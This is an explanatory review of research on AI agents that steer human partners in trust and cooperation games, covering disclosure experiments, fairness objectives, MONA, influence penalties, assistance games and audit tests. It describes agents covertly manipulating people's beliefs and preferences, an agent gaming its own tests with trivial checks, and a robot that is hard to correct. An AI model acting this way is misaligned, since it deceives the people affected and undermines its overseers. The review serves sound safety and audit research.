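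Four players received coins in every round and could put some of them into a shared fund. One player always got 10 coins, and the other three each got the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. The fund grew by 60%, and a planner divided it among the players. People played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. If three of the four players chose a rule, it had a 75% chance of applying in the final rounds, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The researchers trained the planner on simulated players that imitated how people played and voted, and rewarded it for votes.

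With 2,508 new participants, the trained planner won all three contests:

- 66.2% of votes against a rule that divided the fund equally
- 60.8% against a rule that gave each player 1.6 times their own contribution
- 54.5% against a rule that paid people according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed

The planner's rule was close to the last of these, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It also got 62.4% of the votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won.

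Training an agent to win votes partly answers the complaint that the FAIR agent's designers picked equal totals without asking anyone. But a majority can consent to a rule that a minority dislikes. In groups where one player started richer, only about a fifth of the richer players preferred the planner's rule to the one that paid them for their own contributions. Koster and Balaguer acknowledge this danger and suggest building protections for minorities into the reward. A trust game has only one human player, so nobody can outvote them during the game, but they could still meet an agent trained on the votes of people who don't share their idea of fairness.

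The voters also knew less about the rules than the word "consent" suggests. They learned each rule only by playing under it, and didn't know who or what was behind it. An agent trained in this way would do just as well if people were satisfied for mistaken reasons. The researchers did give the planner no memory, to keep its rule simple enough to describe. They acknowledge that people might have behaved differently if someone had explained the rules, and might have preferred the human referees if they had known which referees were human.

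### Disclosing only that the partner is a machine

The main evidence that openness has a drawback comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). In its experiment, bots lost their advantage over human partners once people knew they were playing with bots. The 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection.

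Telling people their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The gap lasted all 50 rounds, although people had plenty of time to see how the bot behaved. People who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more, so this mistrust probably cost people money.

The bot may have helped to keep the gap open. Its algorithm expects less from a partner who defects often, and it then becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A little suspicion at the start could therefore have lasting effects. But people already cooperated less with supposed bots in the second and third rounds, even when the partner's moves up to then had been the same, so the algorithm's reaction can't explain the whole difference. (In Mutzner and colleagues' public-goods game, where nobody could see individual moves, the label had no such effect.)

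Before another 190 people played with a disclosed bot, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told them that the data suggested they would do better if they treated it like a human. This made almost no difference. But the advice did not cover what the bot would do, and the researchers stress that they tested only one kind of transparency. They suggest that others test a description of a bot's learning abilities or its tendency to cooperate.

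An earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), came close to the reverse test. It hid the machine's identity but let the machine announce its plans. It used the same S++ algorithm and added 19 ready-made messages, including proposals, threats and praise. The algorithm chose messages that matched the strategy it was following, and usually did what it had announced. In the last study, 66 people played three games with each other and with the machine. Mutual cooperation between people and the machine doubled when both sides could send messages.

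In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) combined the two kinds of disclosure by telling participants that their partner was an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2, and letting some of them talk to it. Each person played seven prisoner's dilemma games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round.

People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. The AI opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of games whether or not it could talk, so chatting mainly changed what people did. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human partner, a difference of borderline significance. Disclosing a machine's identity therefore doesn't have to reduce cooperation if people can also find out what it intends to do.

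There are two reasons to be careful about the large effect of chat. First, Anwar and Georgalos ran the AI sessions without chat at a different university from the AI sessions with chat. Second, people can use chat to make promises as well as to disclose a plan. Participants kept nearly all of their promises to cooperate, so some of the increase may have come from those promises.

People may also have been too willing to cooperate with the AI. When they could chat before every round, a strategy of cooperating whatever their partner did best fitted about 40% of those playing with the AI, compared with 15% of those playing with a human. Cooperation rarely broke down, so this strategy is hard to distinguish from one that would have punished a defection. If the estimate is right, a machine that explains itself well can lead people to stop checking whether it keeps its word.

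### Disclosing the rule

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment on what people do when they know their opponent's exact rule. The researchers told participants that the opponent was a computer following the Grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. Someone who knows this can work out the best reply without guessing what the opponent will do.

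Only 1–3% of participants made every choice as the theory of rational choice predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Under the announced equal-split rule, then, many investors would probably send less than the amount that would earn them the most, so the 300 units each that the rule makes possible is better seen as a maximum than a forecast.

There is much more research on disclosing nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by preselecting one option, without removing any of the options. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", which would mean that disclosing them makes them less effective.

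*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications to test whether disclosing a nudge weakens it. On average, people were slightly more likely to do what a nudge encouraged when researchers disclosed it, by 0.12 standard deviations. This small benefit may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40, and it disappeared in the studies that also had a group without any nudge. Some disclosures also openly asked people to help the researchers, which could have increased compliance. Still, if nudges depended on secrecy, disclosure should have had a clear negative effect, and the analysis found none.

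*Nudgeability*, a review by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), distinguishes four kinds of disclosure: that a nudge is present, who is behind it, what it is for and how it works. The last two correspond to an agent's goal and its rule. None of them seems to make nudges less effective. In one series of experiments on hypothetical course choices, a preselected option worked better when students learned that the university administration had selected it. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that volunteering the information increased compliance with preselected options online.

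De Ridder and colleagues also conclude that people can't be nudged into something they don't want. This would explain why disclosing a nudge weakens it so little, since people have no reason to resist being steered towards an option they already like.

These findings apply only partly to the FAIR agent. About 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues collected involve preselected options, which people may accept to save effort or because they see them as recommendations. The FAIR agent instead steers with money and adjusts to each investor during the game. Almost all of the studies also took place online or in a laboratory, with little or nothing at stake. The studies suggest that people don't usually resist just because someone admits to steering them, but someone with savings or working hours at stake might react differently.

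### What would an explanation do to the FAIR agent?

The table sets out which kinds of disclosure each group of researchers tested.

| Study | What people knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Identity | Cooperation fell by about 10 points |
| Crandall and colleagues | The machine's plan, but not its identity | Mutual cooperation doubled |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Identity, and the AI's plan through chat | Cooperation rose from 49% to 84% |
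| Koster and colleagues (2025), trained planner | Goal | Earnings well above the proportional rule |
| Koster and colleagues (2025), simple rule | Rule | Similar or slightly lower earnings than the planner, and less inequality |
| Duffy and colleagues | Identity and rule | Very few people consistently chose the best reply |
| Bruns and colleagues | Various facts about a nudge | No clear loss of effect |

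Only the first result shows steering becoming less effective, and in that case people learned what their partner was but nothing about what it would do. If the FAIR agent disclosed only its identity, cautious investors might well start with even smaller amounts.

Disclosing the agent's goal should help, since an investor who expects equal totals has a reason to send more. Disclosing its rule seems riskier, because an investor who knows that the agent repays small investments generously might try to exploit it. But exploiting the agent earns less than cooperating, even under the unrealistically favourable assumption that it never cuts its repayments. If an investor sends 4 units in every round and the agent always returns 75%, the investor earns 25 units per round, or 250 in all, compared with 300 for sending everything and ending with equal totals.

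In theory, then, the FAIR agent's steering doesn't depend on secrecy. But real investors might not believe the explanation or act on it, and the experiment with the Grim strategy gives some reason for doubt. Researchers could test this by comparing investors who know nothing about the trustee with three other groups. The first would be told only that the trustee is a machine, the second would also be told its goal, and the third would be told its rule as well. If investments stayed steady in the first two groups but fell sharply in the third, the steering probably depended on investors' mistaken beliefs about how the agent would repay.

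## How to write the objective of a cooperative agent

A designer who accepts one of the three answers still has to turn it into a training objective. If fairness depends only on the split, a formula that scores the two players' earnings is enough. If it also depends on how the agent reaches the split, the designer has to build that into the reward or the training method too, which is much harder.

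### Scoring the split

The table scores four results of the trust game with three formulas. Each result is given as average earnings per round, and in the last two results the investor sends all 20 units.

| Investor, trustee | Minus the earnings gap | Smaller payoff | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15 | 0 | 15 | 225 |
| 20, 20 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 25, 35 | −10 | 25 | 875 |
| 30, 30 | 0 | 30 | 900 |

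Only the gap score ranks the 25–35 split below 15 each, even though both players earn much more in the 25–35 split. The smaller payoff and the product rank that split higher because they increase whenever both players earn more.

Economists call it maximin to pick the result with the largest smaller payoff. Maximin and the product belong to a family of formulas known as alpha-fairness, which add up

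x^(1−α) / (1−α)

over the players, where x is a player's payoff. At α = 0 this is the joint total. As α approaches 1 the formula ranks results as the product does, and at very high values it ranks them as maximin does. The joint total is 60 in both of the last two rows, so a designer who wants 30 each to beat 25 and 35 has to set α above zero.

The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, but Nash multiplied the players' gains over what they would have without a deal. In the trust game, the investor would have 20 units without a deal and the trustee would have none. If the investor sends everything, the two players have 60 units to divide, and the product of their gains is largest at the equal-gains split, where the investor ends up with 40 and the trustee with 20. So a designer who uses the product still has to decide where to measure gains from, and that decision changes the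 investor's payoff by 10 units a round.

Rewarding the agent for the smaller payoff instead of the gap score also gives it more reason to steer. The FAIR reward stops improving once the investor has sent 50 units over the game, but the smaller payoff keeps rising until the investor has sent all 200. An agent trained on the smaller payoff would try to get more money out of people who already invest 15 units a round, while the FAIR agent has no reason to push them.

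All of these formulas score an open rule and hidden steering the same if the payoffs are the same. Suppose one trustee announces an equal-split rule and keeps to it, another steers investors with a secret forecast, and both games end with 235 for each player. In both games, the gap is zero, the smaller payoff is 235 and the product is 55,225. Any other formula that depends only on the payoffs would also score the two trustees the same. To distinguish them, the objective has to include how the agent acted, what the investor knew, or what the investor would have done otherwise.

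### Fairness in the learning step

Researchers who train several agents together have also tried building fairness into the way the agents learn. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, have each agent calculate two directions in which it could adjust its network. One direction (g) raises the agent's own expected reward, and the other (h) raises the group's average. If the two conflict and the agent is earning less than the average, it moves in the direction

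g − (g·h / |h|²) h

which is its own preferred direction minus the part that would lower the average. With g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 1), for example, the agent moves in the direction (0.5, 0.5). This still raises its own reward, and a small step leaves the average unchanged. An agent that earns more than the average does the reverse, and helps the group without hurting itself.

Kim and Sycara prove that neither quantity falls if the steps are small enough, and that each agent's reward approaches the average as long as such conflicts keep arising. In their tests, which included versions of Harvest where some agents start closer to the apples, groups trained this way did better than groups trained with earlier methods and still shared the rewards fairly.

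Demir and colleagues test a simpler adjustment, which turns the split into an angle. The tangent of the angle is the others' average earnings divided by the agent's own, so an equal split is 45 degrees, and the agent loses points for each degree of deviation. If the trustee earns 35 and the other player earns 25, the trustee's angle is about 35.5 degrees. Because the reward also includes the trustee's own earnings, the trustee would still prefer this result to 15 each unless the penalty exceeded about two points per degree.

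Both methods avoid the gap score's worst problems, but they measure fairness by what the agents earn, so they don't detect hidden steering either. Kim and Sycara's guarantee of equality also holds only if every agent learns by their method, which a human investor won't do.

### One reply for each investment

The simplest way to restrict steering is to make the repayment depend only on the current investment. The designer removes the round number, the memory and the forecast from the trustee's inputs. The trustee's policy is then a list of 21 repayments, one for each investment from 0 to 20, which an investor could read before the game.

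A trustee without a memory can't correct earlier imbalances. With the five repayment levels allowed in the experiment, its best reply to an investment of 10 is to return 25%, which leaves the investor with 17.5 units and the trustee with 22.5. Over ten identical rounds, the gap grows to 50. Finer repayment levels would solve this problem, but the trustee still couldn't make up for a mistake or respond to an investor who changes their approach halfway through.

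A fixed list can still steer people, as Press and Dyson's extortionate player does with a short fixed rule. If the designers choose the list by training it over whole games, training will favour repayments that bring in larger investments later. To prevent this, the designers have to score each round separately, so that what the investor does next can't affect the score for the current repayment. Training the FAIR agent to look one round ahead wouldn't work, because its reward is zero in the first nine rounds and it would have no reason to prefer one repayment to another until the last.

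### No credit for changing the partner

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the agent keep its memory and foresight but stop it from earning reward by changing the person. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that run through the delicate part.

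For the trust game, a designer could treat the investor's willingness to invest as delicate and train the trustee as follows:

1. Choose a default trustee, such as one that repays at random.
2. Use the model of the human investor to predict what this person would send in later rounds if they were playing with the default trustee.
3. Score each possible repayment as if those investments were going to arrive whatever the agent does now.

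This uses the same model that let the FAIR agent steer its partner. The random trustee is a convenient default because the model was trained on data from people who had played with one, so it should predict their behaviour better with a random trustee than with a new strategy.

Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to what has happened to the person but gains nothing by causing it.

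Suppose an investor opens with 4 units, and the model predicts that they would keep sending 4 to the default trustee. An ordinary FAIR agent might return 75% to encourage larger investments. The path-specific agent's objective doesn't count larger investments that its repayments bring about, and any repayment would widen the final gap, so it keeps everything. If the investor later sends 10 units anyway, the agent adjusts its repayments.

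If the model instead predicts that this person will soon be sending around 12 units, the agent can close the gap later whatever it repays now. Every first repayment then gets almost the same score, so the objective doesn't determine which one the agent makes. The designers would need to add another term, such as a small penalty for each round's gap.

The method's main weakness is that an agent can influence someone without an incentive to. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender system, where users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

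Trust doesn't look stable in this sense. A cautious investor who sends 4 units and gets nothing back will probably send less the next time. The agent has discouraged them, though it had no reason to.

The method also depends heavily on the model. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, so they need a simulator or further causal assumptions.

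### Approval in place of foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that doesn't require the designer to mark out a delicate part. It trains an agent to look only one step ahead, but immediately after each action it also gives the agent an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. The agent can learn to act for the long run, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

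The researchers tested this on agents built from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. In one task, the agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests that any program could pass. The agent trained with the new method earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. However, the method keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand, and the researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

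In the trust game, the trustee's reward in each round could be the overseer's approval minus that round's gap. With an investment of 4, returning 75% widens that round's gap by 18 units, so the trustee would do it only if the overseer valued the later benefits at more than 18 points. The trustee could still steer investors, but only if someone had foreseen the effect and endorsed it, and investors can ask to see the reasons.

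The overseer must decide whether to approve an action before seeing whether the investor sends more. If approval depends on results, the agent learns from those results much as it would under ordinary training. Training on votes differs in this respect, because players judged a planner after experiencing its rule.

A designer who wants approval from those affected could ask former investors to be the overseer. They know what it is like to depend on the trustee, and they don't profit from the game they are judging, whereas a current investor might approve any repayment that was large enough. But the agent would still have an incentive to win over whoever gives the approval. Farquhar's team note that an agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but that this can make it easier to get approval for bad actions. Human ratings are also slow to collect. Dezfouli and colleagues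 tried between 200,000 and a million training iterations for their trustee, so in practice a second model would have to imitate the raters, and the agent would learn that model's mistakes.

### A price or a limit on influence

Path-specific objectives remove the reward for changing people. A designer can instead charge the agent for changing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this for a program that picks content for users. They first train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score the recommender's choices by three sets of preferences:

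- the preferences users have at the time
- the preferences they started with
- the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random content

A recommender that changes people's tastes to suit its content scores well when judged by their current preferences and badly when judged by the other preferences. The table gives the results for 1,000 simulated interactions. The far-sighted recommenders plan for long-term engagement, while the short-sighted one considers only the next choice.

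| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender with the penalty was trained on all three scores, so its high sum isn't surprising. The drop of about 30% in engagement by current preferences is more informative, and it is a serious loss for a company that depends on engagement. When the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users, as a company would have to, the sum was still 15.52. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would benefit the recommender.

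For the trust game, the objective could subtract λ points for every unit by which an investment differs from what the person would have sent to a random trustee. In the example of the cautious investor, two generous repayments persuade the person to send 10 units a round instead of 4. This steering improves the trustee's FAIR score by 36 points and shifts the investments by a total of 48 units, so the trustee will steer only if λ is below 0.75.

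This penalty doesn't distinguish exploiting an investor from informing one. An investor who sends more because the last repayment was good may want the same things as before and have learned something true about the trustee. The penalty can also miss the real harm. On average, people sent the MAX agent about 1.5 units less per round than they sent the random trustee, and sent the FAIR agent about one unit more. These shifts are similar in size, but the MAX agent left its partners with 145 units and the FAIR agent left them with 240. A penalty on influence therefore can't replace a good standard for the split.

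Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend this approach in *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical proposal. They argue that people form their preferences partly through dealing with technology, so a system can't leave preferences alone. They propose that designers instead govern how preferences change, for example by capping the system's influence at each step and setting a budget for the whole interaction, both measured against a baseline. An agent that expects a large enough gain will accept a penalty and steer anyway, but a budget limits its influence however large the gain. With a budget of 10 units per game, the FAIR agent's average influence would be just within the limit, and the 48-unit shift would exceed it.

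Kanwal and Tran also separate passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. This would help with the investor who had decided never to risk more than 5 units. A designer could give the agent some freedom to affect how people pursue their goals, and much less freedom to wear down limits they have set for themselves. But the agent would have to know which was which, and it can't tell that from the amount someone invests.

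### Leaving the goal open

So far the designers have chosen the goal. In an assistance game, the human and the machine share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each goal the human might have, updates the probabilities as it watches the human act, and tries to help the human achieve the actual goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tests this on a machine that helps people build structures in the computer game Minecraft without knowing the plan. The paper argues that the machine has no incentive to deceive, because its success depends on the human's true goal and not on the feedback it gets. However, the machine needs an accurate model of how people behave.

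It can also be hard to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps to build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, placing a block on the side is the only sensible move for someone who wants shape A, while someone who wants shape B could sensibly place it on the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, then after the human places a block on the side it rises to

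2b / (1 + b)

A robot that starts at 25% reaches only 40%, so it still builds B. The robot would also have built B if the human had placed the block on top. Whenever b is below a third, nothing the human can do will get them shape A. The researchers solve this with a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what they reveal. This robot takes the block on the side as a deliberate signal for A. They prove that this solves the problem in one step for a certain class of tasks, though assistance games in general are too complex to solve exactly while the robot is working.

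The trust game would be difficult for an assistance agent for the same reason. Suppose an investor trusts the machine to do what they want. They should send all 20 units whether they want as much money as possible, equal totals or equal gains. The machine should return 60 units in the first case, 30 in the second and 40 in the third, but it can't tell from the investment which case it is in. It would have to ask, which would also give investors a say that they lacked in the experiment.

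An assistance agent may still steer in secret. If it believes that a cautious person wants money, it has good reason to make them braver with a large early repayment, whether or not they understand what it is doing. The approach also assumes that the human's goal is fixed, which Kanwal and Tran dispute, and it gives no weight to the trustee's side of the bargain. That hardly matters when the trustee has no use for money, but a machine that negotiates for a company or another person can't simply adopt its partner's wishes.

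### What a ban on influence costs

The methods that remove an agent's influence most completely do the least for people who need that influence. Suppose again that an investor opens with 4 units and would keep sending 4 each round without encouragement. If the agent is the trustee and is barred from influencing the investor, it keeps everything it receives, and the game ends with 160 units for the investor and 120 for the trustee. If two generous repayments instead gave the investor the confidence to send all 20 units in each of the remaining eight rounds, each player could finish with 268, which is 108 more for the investor and 148 more for the trustee.

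This example is favourable, because few cautious people would become so bold after two rounds. But Duque and colleagues found something similar in their climate simulation. They gave some groups a large extra reward for investing in climate-friendly companies, and let agents in other groups influence one another's learning. The groups that used influence ended up wealthier and spent less on climate measures. So changing agents' rewards may not be a good substitute for letting them influence each other's learning.

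A designer can keep much of this benefit by allowing only influence that works on informed people. The agent would choose from a set of rules short enough to announce, and training would score each rule by the smaller payoff when the simulated investors know the rule. The rule that refunds small investments in full and divides large ones equally would be a strong candidate, since it encourages cautious people without costing them anything. Training would still reward the agent for changing what its partner does, but the agent couldn't gain from a mistaken belief about how it repays, because the simulated investors would know the rule.

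This needs new data, because the 232 people whose choices trained the human model did not know of any rule, and Duffy and colleagues' experiment with the Grim strategy shows that informed people often don't make the choice that would earn them the most. The designers would have to collect data from games in which people had read various rules, and fit a new model to it. The agent would also be less able to tailor its repayments to each person, and might earn people somewhat less than a secret strategy would.

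### Tests for an auditor

An outsider can most easily check whether an agent steers by testing whether its reply to the same investment varies with the round or the history of the game. An auditor with access to the FAIR agent could feed it an investment of 10 units after thousands of different simulated histories and compare the repayments. The agent would fail this test, because its repayments shifted as the game went on.

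Dezfouli and colleagues took this as a sign of steering, but a trustee that only corrects earlier imbalances would fail as well. If the investor is ahead by D units and now sends 10, the repayment that makes the totals equal is

10 − D/2

This is 10 units if the players are level, nothing if the investor is 20 ahead, and 20 units if the trustee is 20 ahead. The trustee can work this out from a record of what each player has earned, without a forecast.

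A better version of the test holds the gap and the round constant. Suppose one investor sends 5 units and then 20, and another sends 20 and then 5. If the trustee returns nothing for the 5 and half of the tripled money for the 20, each investor has earned as much as the trustee after two rounds. If both then send 10, a trustee that only corrects imbalances should treat them alike, but one that forecasts might be more generous to the investor whose investments have just fallen.

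Even then, a difference in replies doesn't prove that the agent is steering its partner. The FAIR agent has only a compressed memory of the game, so it might misjudge the gap in one of the two cases. A constant reply doesn't rule out steering either, because an agent's designers may have picked a fixed list of repayments for its effect on people.

An auditor could next check whether the agent's behaviour depends on its model of the partner by replacing the model's memory and predictions with average values during a game. If the repayments stayed the same, the agent wasn't adapting its steering to the individual, but it might still be steering. In the task with the shapes, Dezfouli and colleagues' machine had no information about how a particular person was responding, but it still increased people's errors because it had learned in training what generally causes them. If the repayments did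 change, this might only mean that the agent had lost its record of who was ahead.

The auditor can get a clearer answer by training a new agent with the same reward on recorded investments that don't respond to repayments, then comparing it with the original. The comparison should concentrate on people who invest very little throughout. With them, every repayment widens the final gap, so an agent that can't influence anyone should keep everything. If the original agent is generous to these people and the new one isn't, the original was generous in order to influence later investments. This would establish that the agent steers, but not that the steering is unfair.

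An auditor without access to the agent could examine its users' behaviour, as George and colleagues propose. Their method also detected a change in the shapes task, where the machine had no information about the individual. For the shape people were supposed to ignore, the point at which their leaning settled moved from −2.81 to +1.32.

Finally, an auditor could check whether the result holds under disclosure by running a smaller version of the disclosure experiment, with one group of investors who know nothing about the trustee and another who know its goal and method. At the original rates of pay, a group of 155 people would cost about $430. If the informed investors send and earn as much as the others, the agent doesn't depend on keeping investors uninformed.

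A drop in investment would be harder to interpret, because people might not have believed or understood the explanation. The auditor could ask them to predict a few repayments before the game starts. If the people who predict correctly also invest less, the agent was probably relying on people's ignorance. If only the people who predict badly invest less, the designers need a better explanation or a simpler rule.
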